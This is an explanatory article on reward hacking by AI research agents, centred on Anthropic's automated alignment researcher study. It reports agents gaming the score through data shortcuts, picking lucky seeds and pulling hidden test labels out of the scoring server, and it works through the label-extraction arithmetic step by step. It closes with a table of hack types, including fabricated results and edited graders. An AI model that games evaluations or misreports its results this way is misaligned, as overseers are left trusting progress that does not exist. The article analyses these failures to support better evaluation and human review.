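# Reward hacking by AI research agents, and why verifiable tasks still need human review

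## AI research agents and the scores they optimise

An AI research agent is a language model with tools that plans, codes, runs and revises experiments with little or no human direction. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), defines these agents as systems that choose the next step without a person in at least one stage of the research. People usually give such an agent a number to improve, such as the accuracy of a model it trains, and leave it to work for hours or days. Reward hacking, or gaming the score, means raising that number in a way that does not serve the purpose of the research.

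### The research cycle

Autoresearch, a code repository by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a minimal version of this work. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) describes it as a loop that runs overnight, unattended. The agent changes some training code, runs an experiment of fixed length, evaluates the result, keeps or discards the change, records what happened and starts again.

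*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which set Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to work on Quran recitation data, has stricter rules. The agent tries one idea per experiment and saves a permanent snapshot of its code before testing it. It then runs a fixed scoring program and logs the outcome. The agent keeps the change if the score went up and otherwise restores the previous version. A run ends after 30 experiments or an hour, or earlier if about 15 experiments bring no improvement. The agent may edit its own solution and helper files. It can read the scoring program but not alter it.

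Larger set-ups add reading and writing to this loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built agents called automated alignment researchers (AARs) to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the later of Anthropic's two 2026 studies, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had five AARs work in parallel on one fault in a small language model, such as a tendency to deceive. Each AAR read a survey of earlier methods and a leaderboard, searched the web, ranked a few candidate ideas and wrote up the top-ranked one as a short paper before training anything. After a check of its code, it trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. It posted the outcome to a shared forum, then began again in a fresh session with a memory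 file of what it had tried.

Most attempts by AI research agents bring no improvement. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, logged 1,197 trials in which no person chose a proposal, edited the code or overrode a score. The agents kept 45 of the changes. Another 592 trials ran properly but brought no gain, and the rest failed in other ways, such as crashing or exceeding a size or time limit.

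With a hit rate under 4%, attempts have to be quick to judge, which is much of why developers give agents tasks with a computable score. On one task, ten agents working in parallel got through about 18 trials an hour, and each needed the verdicts on earlier trials to choose its next one, so waiting for human judges would have slowed the work. A verifiable task avoids this delay because a fixed procedure computes success. Anthropic's researchers also call such tasks "outcome-gradable". *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language account of the earlier study, acknowledges that the company picked a problem unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

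Chen and colleagues also give a safety reason. People can miss an agent's errors on tasks that are hard to judge, whereas on the paper's tasks "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works".

Automatic checking has a good record. Ding and colleagues trace it back to AutoML, software that searched for good model designs within a space that people had defined beforehand. They count formal proof as the purest case, since a proof-checking program verifies every step. But automatic checks differ in what they establish. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the theorem as stated is true, whereas a 90% test score shows only that the model got 90% of those questions right, and any broader claim is an inference. Research agents also have many more ways to raise a score than AutoML programs did, because they can write whatever code they like instead of choosing from predefined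 options.

### Goal, score and scorer

Suppose a company asks an agent to build a better spam filter. The intended goal is to reduce junk in customers' inboxes over the coming months without losing real mail. The company can't measure that yet, so it takes 1,000 old messages that its staff have labelled as spam or genuine. A filter's score is the percentage of these messages it classifies correctly. The scorer is everything that produces the score: the messages and their labels, the script that compares the filter's answers with the labels, and the rules on what the agent may submit.

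A program can score well without achieving the goal, even when the scorer works correctly. If most of the labelled spam happened to arrive over one weekend, a filter that blocks all weekend mail will do well on the 1,000 messages but will also block legitimate mail that customers want. The scorer can also be flawed. If the agent can open the file that contains the labels, it can write a program that copies them and scores 100% but can't filter new mail.

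Ning and colleagues faced both problems when they asked agents to cut the time it takes to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They accepted a result only if the classifier averaged at least 96% accuracy. Without that threshold, the fastest method would be to skip training altogether. They also kept the timer in a script outside the code the agents could edit, because an agent that writes the line printing the time can make it print any number.

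### Where the idea of reward hacking comes from

The idea predates research agents by decades and is usually traced to Goodhart's law, which goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) explains the law as the tendency of a measure to stop measuring well once people make it the target, and gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. The robot normally uses bleach in proportion to the cleaning it does, so bleach use looks like a fair measure of work. But if it is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain. Similarly, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes instead of cleaning.

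Amodei and colleagues saw such cases as symptoms of a general problem. They expected more of them as agents and environments grew more complex, because a complex agent has more strategies available and is more likely to find one that exploits a flaw in the reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) later gave the first formal definition, under which a stand-in reward is hackable if some change of behaviour can raise it while lowering the true reward. The paper's examples include a boat in a racing game that circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track, and universities that reject their best applicants to look selective.

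In this older literature, "reward" literally means the number that a training algorithm uses to adjust the system. When a research agent games a benchmark, its weights often stay fixed during the run, and it uses the score to decide what to try next. The term now covers both situations. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour from across machine learning and argues that models trained on internet-scale data still engage in reward hacking and can even make the problem worse.

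### Test data, repeated tries and luck

Machine learning developers routinely split their data to avoid overestimating how well a model performs. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split the one simple trick the field depends on. A model learns from the training data. Its developers use separate validation data to choose between versions, for example to decide how long to train. At the end, they use the test data to estimate how well the chosen version performs on material that played no part in building or choosing it.

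That estimate is only good while the test data stay out of the choosing. In the University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, a course handbook, the advice is to use them once if possible. The handbook imagines a researcher whose method gets 64% on 100 test items while a rival method gets 68%, and who then notices a setting to alter. On 100 items, chance alone typically moves a score of that size by about five points. Say the researcher tries twenty altered versions, none of them truly better than 64%. If the twenty scores varied independently, the best would come out at around 73% on average, well ahead of the rival, with no improvement anywhere. (Versions of one method tend to fail on the same items, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it goes in the same direction.)

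Google's *Datasets*, part of an introductory machine-learning course, describes validation and test sets as wearing out with repeated use, and agents wear them out quickly. Chen and colleagues note that the AAR result they compare with human proposals is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and that choosing the highest of many noisy scores biases the result upwards.

Strictly speaking, a held-out test is one that the agent neither sees nor receives scores on while it works, but researchers often use the term more loosely. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's earlier study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues hid the labels of their held-out test set but let the agents submit predictions for scoring without limit. The researchers acknowledge that this made it, in effect, a validation set.

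Test data also vary in how closely they resemble the training data. An in-distribution test uses the same kind of material as the training set, while an out-of-distribution test uses a different source or harder material. In Wen and colleagues' coding task, the training and in-distribution problems were easy to medium, and the out-of-distribution problems were medium-hard to very hard. A method that learned something general should lose less of its score on the out-of-distribution test than one that learned a quirk of the training source, although a quirk common to both sources will still help on that test.

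Scores also depend on luck in training. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In training, it can determine a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees examples, so the same recipe produces somewhat different models and scores under different seeds. Researchers usually address this by running several seeds, as Chen and colleagues did when they trained each human-proposed method with three. Someone who runs fifty and reports only the best repeats the mistake of the twenty versions, even though the method stays the same. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a score was picked this way. Of the 24 research systems whose records Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result.

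### Weak-to-strong supervision

Anthropic gave its first AARs the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a stronger model using only the imperfect labels of a weaker one. Developers steer today's language models largely by having people rate answers and reinforcing the ones that rate well. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argued that this will stop working reliably once models produce things people cannot judge, such as a million lines of extremely complicated code. People would then be weak supervisors of more capable models. Nobody can test that situation directly yet, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

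The researchers first trained the small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those flawed labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to get a ceiling for comparison. The hope is that the student already has most of the relevant ability from its earlier training on text, so that the weak labels only need to point it towards the right task and it doesn't copy the teacher's errors, as one might expect it to.

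To measure how far that hope comes true, Burns and colleagues introduced the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

In a hypothetical case, the weak teacher has an accuracy of 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%. The student has gained 15 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it matches the ceiling. It is negative if the student does worse than its teacher, as happened on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025). Because the gap in the hypothetical case is only 20 points, each point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05, which magnifies the effect of a lucky random seed.

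On language tasks, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the performance gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, and nearly 80% after they added a training term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions. Results were much poorer when the student had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to how developers steer models. The researchers also noted that the comparison with human supervision may make the method look better than it is. A small model's errors may not resemble human errors, and it may be easier to draw out human-level ability from a student trained on a great deal of human-level work than to draw out abilities no human has shown from a future system.

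PGR is convenient to automate because it takes only three accuracies, two subtractions and a division. But someone has to hold the correct labels for the test data, and the scorer has to keep them from the agent. A person supervising a superhuman model would not have those labels. The formula also does not measure how the student reached its 75%. The PGR is 0.75 whether the student learned from the weak teacher or the correct answers leaked into its training. Anthropic chose the task because a machine could grade it, but after watching its agents work on it, the company concluded that automated researchers need both evaluations they cannot tamper with and people to inspect their results and methods.

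## The weak-to-strong experiment and how its agents gamed the score

On 14 April 2026, Anthropic published its first study of automated alignment researchers, in which Wen and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel on weak-to-strong supervision. In five days, the agents far outscored two of the researchers, who had spent a week on the same problem. The agents also found five ways to raise the score that did little or nothing to improve weak-to-strong supervision.

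### The experiment

The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a language model from Alibaba with half a billion parameters. The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has four billion. Wen and colleagues wanted a teacher that beat random guessing but was much weaker than the student, so that there was a performance gap to recover. They also wanted small models, because the agents had to try many ideas in a few days. Each training run took less than two hours.

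On all three testbeds, the model makes a binary choice. In chat, it picks which of two replies to the same message people would prefer. In maths, it judges whether a proposed solution is right, and in coding, whether a program is right. Each testbed had an in-distribution and an out-of-distribution test. In maths, for example, the training problems came from a larger general collection, and the out-of-distribution problems came from the 2024 and 2025 papers of the AIME, an American competition for strong school students.

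The researchers worked hard to rule out easy routes to a high score. They made sure a model could not pass by recalling text from its original training. In the coding data, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that a model could not do well by calling all the hard ones wrong. They also collected programs from a variety of language models so that one model's style would not reveal the answers. The agents still gamed the maths and coding tasks. The researchers therefore ran the main search on chat, which was harder to game, and used maths and coding to test whether the winning methods worked elsewhere.

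Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The researchers had removed every correct label from it, for both the training and test data, but the agent could still read the test questions. To check its progress, the agent sent predictions to a remote server that held the answers, and the server returned a PGR. The agent could submit as many times as it wanted.

This keeps the answer file away from the agent, but the server can't check where a prediction came from. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) makes the same point about machine-learning competitions, where a submission is a list of labels and the organiser never learns how the competitor got them. The protection also depends on how people run the software. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the study's published code, warns that the agent may be able to access the true labels in the simplest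 mode, which runs it as an ordinary process on the user's own machine.

The agents had helper functions for training models, working code for the earlier methods, a forum for sharing findings and a place to store code. The researchers kept the important logs outside the sandboxes in case an agent deleted them by accident. They did not prescribe a workflow. In early trials, a fixed sequence of steps had made results worse by pushing agents into full training runs before they had checked whether the idea was sound. Without the sequence, agents tended to run a small experiment first.

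### Two people against nine agents

For the human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The simplest trained the student on all of the teacher's labels, and a second used only the labels the teacher was confident about. A third relied on the student's own untrained guesses. The fourth trained the student to write critiques that helped the teacher judge. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat.

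The nine agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work. Model use and computing cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. If the teacher's accuracy were 60% and the ceiling were 80%, the human-tuned student would reach 64.6% and the agents' student would reach 79.4%.

The comparison is lopsided because the two researchers tuned existing methods, while the nine agents could invent new ones. *takes on automating alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people would have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that a large volume of cheap experiments may make up for a lack of "research taste", a researcher's sense of which ideas are likely to work. Whether a result came from insight or volume matters when interpreting the score, because every extra scored attempt is another chance of a lucky result. It may not matter to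 someone who only wants a better training method.

The researchers steered the search a little by giving each agent a vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, or reweighting the training data. Another was "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 454*), where elicitation means drawing out what a model already knows. A second team of nine agents, which had no starting points, soon crowded into a few directions, such as training the student on its own predictions. It made much slower progress but still reached almost three times the human baseline. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, treats setting directions as the only meaningful part people played in the research, but people also built the testbeds and noticed when agents were gaming them.

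Many of the methods look like ordinary research. One that scored 0.68 trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. Another, which scored 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a signal that separates true from false and used it to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. It then adjusted the student so that swapping the order of the two replies didn't change its verdict. Wen and colleagues could follow what such methods did, and checking them took far less time than devising them would have.

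### Shortcuts in the maths and coding data

For maths, the testbed contains several proposed solutions to the same problem, and one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct. As a shortcut, it skipped the teacher and told the student always to choose that answer.

Suppose eight solutions to a problem end in 42, 42, 42, 42, 42, 17, 40 and 56. Marking the five 42s as correct and the other three as wrong will often be right for all eight, because solvers who make mistakes tend to make different ones. This raises PGR, which depends only on how many verdicts are correct, even though the agent only counts matching answers and does no mathematics. The agent skipped the supervision, so the student learned nothing from the teacher's labels. The rule also can't check a single solution to a new problem, because there are no other answers to compare it with.

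On the coding testbed, the researchers took programs from many language models as a precaution, but this gave the agents another way to game the score. One agent worked out how to group the programs by the model that wrote them, and which groups contained more correct programs. Models differ in how well they code, so authorship predicts correctness. Suppose two models each wrote half the programs, and 75% of the first model's programs work but only 25% of the second's. An agent that labels all of the first model's programs correct and all of the second's wrong will be right 75% of the time without evaluating any individual program. The researchers' balancing by difficulty does not prevent this, because the trick doesn't rely on difficulty. An agent without the correct labels could learn which group is better from the teacher's rough labels, or by submitting a guess and looking at the PGR.

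A student trained this way has learned to recognise which model wrote a program. It would miss every bug in the better model's programs, and it would have no basis for judging programs that all came from one model, which is the usual situation when a developer wants to check a new system's code.

Agents also wrote and ran tests to find out which programs worked. This gives very accurate labels without using the teacher or the student. A good engineer would do the same in everyday software work, so whether it counts as cheating depends on the instructions. But it achieves nothing as research on weak-to-strong supervision, because the coding task stood in for work that the supervisor cannot check. A developer who can run a test does not need a weak teacher. The method also cannot help judge which of two chat replies is better, because there is no program to run.

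### Getting answers out of the score

The other two hacks exploited the scoring itself. One was to pick lucky random seeds. In what Wen and colleagues call an extreme case, an agent trained the same kind of model under many seeds, kept whichever one the server scored highest, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Luck can raise the score each round even though the training method stays the same. The 0.93 method also trained 16 seeds, but it averaged their predictions, which reduces the influence of luck. Chen and colleagues later found that re-running a model in the hope of a higher score was the most common form of cheating in Anthropic's August study.

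The last hack extracted the hidden labels from the server. An agent can submit its predictions, change one of them, and submit again. Because each question has only two possible answers, the version with the higher PGR has the right answer to that question.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Take a test of 500 questions, a teacher at 60% accuracy and a ceiling of 80%. One question is worth 1/500 of the accuracy, or 0.2 percentage points, and the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points, so each additional right answer changes the PGR by

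0.2 / 20 = 0.01

Suppose the student's accuracy is 75%, which makes its PGR 0.75. The agent changes the answer to question 212 from A to B and leaves the other 499 alone. If the server returns 0.76, the right answer is B; if it returns 0.74, the right answer is A, and the agent changes it back. Either way, the agent has learned a label that the researchers had removed from its sandbox.

The agents were selective about this. They estimated how unsure their model was of each prediction, took the five most uncertain questions and recovered the labels for those. On a question where the model is no better than a coin flip, it has on average half a right answer, and knowing the label makes that a whole one, for an average gain of 0.005. Where the model is right 95% of the time, the same submission gains only 0.0005 on average. With five coin-flip questions, the agent expects 2.5 right answers beforehand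 and has five afterwards:

2.5 × 0.01 = 0.025

The gain in any one case could be anything from 0, if all five guesses happened to be right already, to 0.05.

An increase of 0.025 is small next to 0.97, but the trick works just as well on further questions. With 100 more submissions, an agent could settle 100 coin-flip questions and add about 0.5 to its PGR. An agent that recovered all 500 labels would have an accuracy of 100% and a PGR of 2, twice that of a student trained on correct labels. That would be hard to miss, but smaller gains would look like progress. The recovered labels are worthless outside the test because they apply only to those 500 questions and don't make the student better at answering new ones.

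Competition organisers knew about this kind of leak long before research agents existed. Blum and Hardt describe how Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, limited how often people could submit and to some extent how precisely it reported their scores, because scores reveal information about the withheld labels. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) demonstrates an attack on a leaderboard that displays every submission's score. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that happen to score above chance and combines them by majority vote. On a test of 1,000 items, the score rose from 0.5 to 0.8 within 1,000 submissions without the attacker learning anything about the subject.

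### Patches, caps and disqualified entries

Wen and colleagues report that they had predicted none of these hacks. The leak through the score was foreseeable in principle, given the literature on leaderboards. Sorting programs by author was much harder to foresee, because it exploited a step the researchers had taken to prevent a different shortcut. After the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ways to game it, which the researchers had not expected either.

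The researchers found that limiting submissions suppressed the last two hacks only when the limit was very tight, at around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and the same hacks came back. Recovering five labels one at a time takes six submissions, one to get a starting score and five that each change a single answer. An agent limited to ten submissions would have only four left for testing research ideas, while an agent with a hundred would have 94. A limit also does little to stop an agent that runs programs against tests, because that agent can check its labels without the score.

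Blum and Hardt's remedy was to make the score less informative. Under their system, called the Ladder, the leaderboard changes only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and it then shows a rounded score. With a margin of 0.05 in the invented test above, changing one answer would produce no visible change. The margin is essential because if the server reported only whether a submission had beaten the previous best, an agent could still change one answer and learn its label. Neither version would have stopped the three shortcuts in the maths and coding data, because they produce large improvements in accuracy that any working scorer would report.

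Testing on different data is the standard defence against such shortcuts, but it failed here. On maths and coding, high-scoring methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the out-of-distribution tests. Those tests changed the source or difficulty of the problems but apparently left the patterns intact. The most common answer to a competition problem can still be the right one, a better model's programs are still more often correct when the problems get harder, and tests can be run on hard programs as well as easy ones. The out-of-distribution data would have exposed a student model that relied on the wording of easy problems, for example. The researchers would have needed a test with one solution per problem, or programs by a single author, to expose these shortcuts, and they would have had to think of the shortcut before they could build the test. Wen and colleagues recommend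 letting agents work on several domains and datasets at once, then trying their methods on new datasets.

Anthropic says the hacks do not invalidate its results because it detected and disqualified the hacked entries. This addresses only the hacks it detected. Evidence that the remaining entries are sound has to come from how their methods perform outside the test set on which the agents developed them.

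### How much of the 0.97 to believe

Even without hacking, the 0.97 would be somewhat too high, because the test set was also used as a validation set. How much this inflates a score depends on the amount of test data and what the agents can do with it.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) provides the most reassuring evidence. The researchers had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds each, with a score on the same validation data after every round. On all eight, the validation scores stayed close to scores on data the agents never saw. The researchers favour the explanation that successful recipes are short. In 38 of 41 cases, a fresh agent closely matched the original when given only the training data and a 32-token description of the recipe, which is too short to encode the quirks of thousands of validation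 examples.

Those experiments are an uncertain guide to Anthropic's for two reasons. The validation sets were large, with at least 5,000 examples on most tasks, so one example made little difference to the score. The agents also could not see the validation examples, whereas Anthropic's agents could see the test questions and change individual predictions. Bertran and colleagues did give agents direct access to the validation data in other runs, some with smaller validation sets or deliberately noisy labels, and told them to maximise the score by any means. In those runs, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate data at 38 of 102 checkpoints, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples.

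An agent can overfit without such access if there is little enough data. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, describes an attempt to estimate a new model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. A coding agent searched for a good way to choose the 32, using results from six existing models, and was told only the average error of each attempt. Over 34 attempts, the error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

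Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, studied a case in between. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and every round used the same 2,000 or 10,000 test examples to select which changes to keep. Under the usual selection rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not improvements on fresh data. However, a much stricter rule that accepted no false improvements led to about the same final performance as the best of the usual rules, so most of the overall progress in those runs was sound.

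By a rough calculation for the invented test of 500 questions, chance typically moves an accuracy near 80% by about 1.8 points, or 0.09 of PGR. Picking the best of several hundred equally good and independent methods would then inflate the PGR by about 0.2 to 0.3, and by less if the methods resembled one another. The agents beat the human baseline by 0.74, so luck is unlikely to explain most of their lead. Deliberate extraction of labels could explain all of it, unless the researchers caught it or the methods also work elsewhere. Recovering the labels of about 150 questions that a model would otherwise get right half the time would be enough, since each would add 0.005 on average.

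Wen and colleagues also tested two methods that the agents had developed on chat by applying them to maths and coding. They could adjust numerical settings but not add or remove any part of a method. The best method, the one that scored 0.97, reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The second reached 0.75 on maths, but on coding it made the student worse than its teacher. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which are much less accurate for code than for maths.

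| Method and task | PGR |
|---|---|
| Best human-tuned method, chat | 0.23 |
| Agents' best method, chat | 0.97 |
| Agents' best method, maths | 0.94 |
| Agents' best method, coding | 0.47 |
| Agents' second method, maths | 0.75 |
| Agents' second method, coding | below 0 |

The 0.94 on maths is the strongest evidence that the agents found something useful. A lucky seed on the chat test or a recovered chat label would not help with a maths problem, so the improvement must come from the method. The adjusted settings may have inflated the result somewhat. Two methods are also a small sample, and weaker evidence if they were the two highest scorers, as Anthropic's news post says. Wen and colleagues describe them as representative. But the inflation would have to be very large to explain the difference between 0.23 and 0.94. It seems fair to conclude that the best method is much better than the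 human-tuned ones on chat and maths, that its advantage on coding is smaller, and that the second decimal place of 0.97 deserves little weight.

The researchers also tried a method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's news post calls the method the agents' "most effective method", and Clark repeats the description. The technical account by Wen and colleagues identifies it as EM posterior, one of the top performers but with a PGR of 0.78 on chat, so the test provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

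The EM posterior method first prompts the untrained student to choose the better of two replies, in several wordings and both orders, and records how strongly it favours one. It then estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of example and combines the two sources using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% probability of being better, while the teacher, which is right 60% of the time on such examples, picks B. The weight for A is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and the weight for B is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the probability of A is 0.32 / 0.44, or 73%, and the method favours A despite the teacher's label. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method then repeats the estimate twice with the improved student.

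If the student leans only 52% towards A, the weights become 0.208 for A and 0.288 for B, and the teacher's label stands. Something close to this happened with Sonnet 4. The base model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels, so the method added almost nothing. Wen and colleagues suspect, and may be right, that the problem was how they asked the model, since they had it answer with a single letter without reasoning first. They also conclude more generally that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data on which the agents found them, and that an idea carries over only if those features are present again.

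## Telling gaming apart from overfitting and legitimate shortcuts

A method that works only on the data where an agent found it may be a hack, a case of overfitting or a sound method with a narrow range, and the score alone doesn't show which. An overfitted method fits accidents of the data used to build or choose it, so its score falls on new data from the same source. A gamed score may hold up on new data because the same trick can work there too. A legitimate shortcut saves effort and still delivers what the people who set the task wanted.

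The spam filter described earlier could do any of these. If it blocks all weekend mail, it has overfitted. If it copies the labels, it games the score. If it checks each sender against a public list of known spammers without reading the message, it takes a shortcut that customers would be happy with.

### When a score can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues define when a score can be gamed. They call a true reward and the proxy used in its place hackable if the two rank at least one pair of behaviours in opposite orders.

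Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the robot earns a reward of 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. This proxy is hackable because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would value at 2. If the robot also earns 1 for the bedroom, the reward and the owner's values never rank two cleaning plans in opposite orders, because the one unrewarded room can at most cancel out one rewarded room.

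A proxy that ignores differences between rooms can also be hackable. If a robot earns 1 for every room, the proxy is safe when the owner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, but it becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2. The robot then earns more for the attic and bedroom together (2) than for the kitchen (1), even though the owner values the kitchen (3) more than the other two combined (2.5).

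The paper's main theorem covers agents that can vary their behaviour continuously, for example by cleaning a room with any probability. For these agents, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two measures treats all behaviours as equal. The reward that left out only the kitchen fails this condition. It gives an average of 0.5 to a robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, and 0 to a robot that always cleans only the kitchen, although the owner values them at 0.5 and 1. The proxy is still hackable when only behaviours that score close to the maximum are considered.

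By this standard almost every benchmark is hackable, so the definition can't separate honest results from gamed ones. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition counts disagreements between the proxy and the true reward even over behavior that no agent is likely to find, such as a dishwashing robot neglecting the dishes to solve climate change.

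The definition is also too narrow for research agents because it requires the true reward to fall. An agent that re-runs a model until it gets a lucky score raises the proxy without changing the true reward, and most people would still call that gaming.

### Looking at how the agent got the score

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition that counts a research agent's run as reward hacking when the agent earns its score by "subverting the measurement" instead of doing the task. Trying many ideas, using pretrained models and saving computing power are all legitimate, provided the agent still does the real task. Because this definition depends on how the agent got its score, someone has to read the trajectory, the full record of the run, to find hacking.

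The same paper illustrates why a score alone can't distinguish a leaked answer key from a test that is too easy, since both can produce perfect scores. The researchers asked an agent to build benchmarks that other models would find difficult. In a run without human direction, one of those models scored 100 on each of the first three versions. A language model reviewed the versions against five quality criteria and found that the first failed all five and the third failed two. Elsewhere, the reviewer found answers that had leaked into files the test-takers could read.

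Li and colleagues say that the judgement comes down to whether people would find the behaviour acceptable. Four more specific questions make that judgement easier:

- Did the method serve the intended goal?
- Did it break a stated rule?
- Could the agent tell what people wanted?
- Did it conceal anything?

Whether the score is evidence of progress depends on whether the method served the goal. If it didn't, good answers to the other three questions don't make the result useful. Rules are easier to check, but they match the goal only roughly, so an agent can game a score without breaking any rule, or break a rule, such as a time limit, while doing honest work.

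An exploit reveals more about an agent if the agent could tell what people wanted. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack, where the aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Few agents get that far, so developers commonly trained them on the game's running score instead. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. Nothing in their training indicated that people wanted something else. A language model that has read a description of the research problem has much more information about what people want.

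Concealment matters because people can discard a trick that an agent reports openly. But a misleading result does not prove that the agent intended to mislead. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched a robotic hand on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The hand learned to sit between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. Training had reinforced whatever the viewers approved of.

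### Hard cases

Some of Anthropic's agents ran programs against tests, which is sensible in everyday software work but useless for a study of weak supervision. The agents could have inferred this, since they had a weak teacher's labels and working code for several ways of learning from them. Whether they broke a rule depends on the wording of their instructions, and a ban on running code would be awkward for agents that constantly need to run it. The write-up also matters, because a reader can easily set the result aside if the agent states that its labels came from tests, but may believe the result if the agent presents the score as progress on weak-to-strong supervision.

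Choosing the most frequent answer from many attempts is harder to classify. It is a respectable way to solve a maths problem, and it isn't overfitting, because it should keep much of its accuracy on fresh problems as long as each comes with several attempts. Its only flaw is that the student learns nothing from its teacher.

A model can also pick up a pattern of this kind without anyone intending it. A student trained normally on the teacher's labels might come to favour programs in a certain style because a strong model wrote them. Researchers call this shortcut learning and usually blame the dataset. If an agent notices the pattern and deliberately builds it into the method, the predictions may be identical, but the agent has bypassed the supervision it was supposed to study. Neither result is useful as research on supervision, and the deliberate version also gives reason to doubt the agent's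 other results.

Re-running an unchanged model until it scores well does not serve the goal, because it does not improve the method. The rules may well allow it, though. Wen and colleagues let their agents submit as often as they liked, so submitting every seed exceeded no limit. Whether running many seeds counts as gaming depends mostly on how the agent reports the results. Training with 20 seeds is good practice if the agent reports the average and the spread, but it becomes gaming if the agent presents the best score as typical.

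A method that works on only one dataset may still be an honest result. The method from Anthropic's April study that worked on maths but failed on coding involved no rule-breaking or concealment, and the researchers could explain why it failed. An agent would mislead people only if it claimed that the method worked everywhere.

Researchers can tell a narrow method from an overfitted one by testing both on new data from the original source, where only the narrow method keeps its advantage. But a trick that exploits the dataset, such as choosing the most frequent answer, also keeps its advantage, so someone has to look at how a method works to tell whether it is legitimate.

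People do these things too. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) note that researchers usually use a test set more than once, and that testing many predictors and reporting the best is a well-known source of error. A person who reports the best of 20 seeds gets the same inflated score as an agent that does so, and the four questions have the same answers. It would be unfair to call this tuning when a colleague does it and hacking when an agent does. Using human acceptance as the standard therefore has a weakness, because researchers have long accepted some habits that inflate scores. Agents make the habit more damaging because they can complete hundreds of runs in a few days and have no reputation to lose.

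### Eight kinds of hack

Li and colleagues sorted the hacks they observed into eight categories and used these to build HackBench, a test of automated monitors. The examples come from tasks in ResearchGym and AutoLab, two collections of machine-learning research problems.

| Category | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Makes up or duplicates results | Writes result files that report a perfect score for a search system |
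| Grader hijack | Changes the evaluation code or something it depends on | Edits the grader to keep the best seed instead of the average |
| Label leakage | Uses held-out data to train, choose or predict | Adds the test set to the training data, with up to ten copies of each item |
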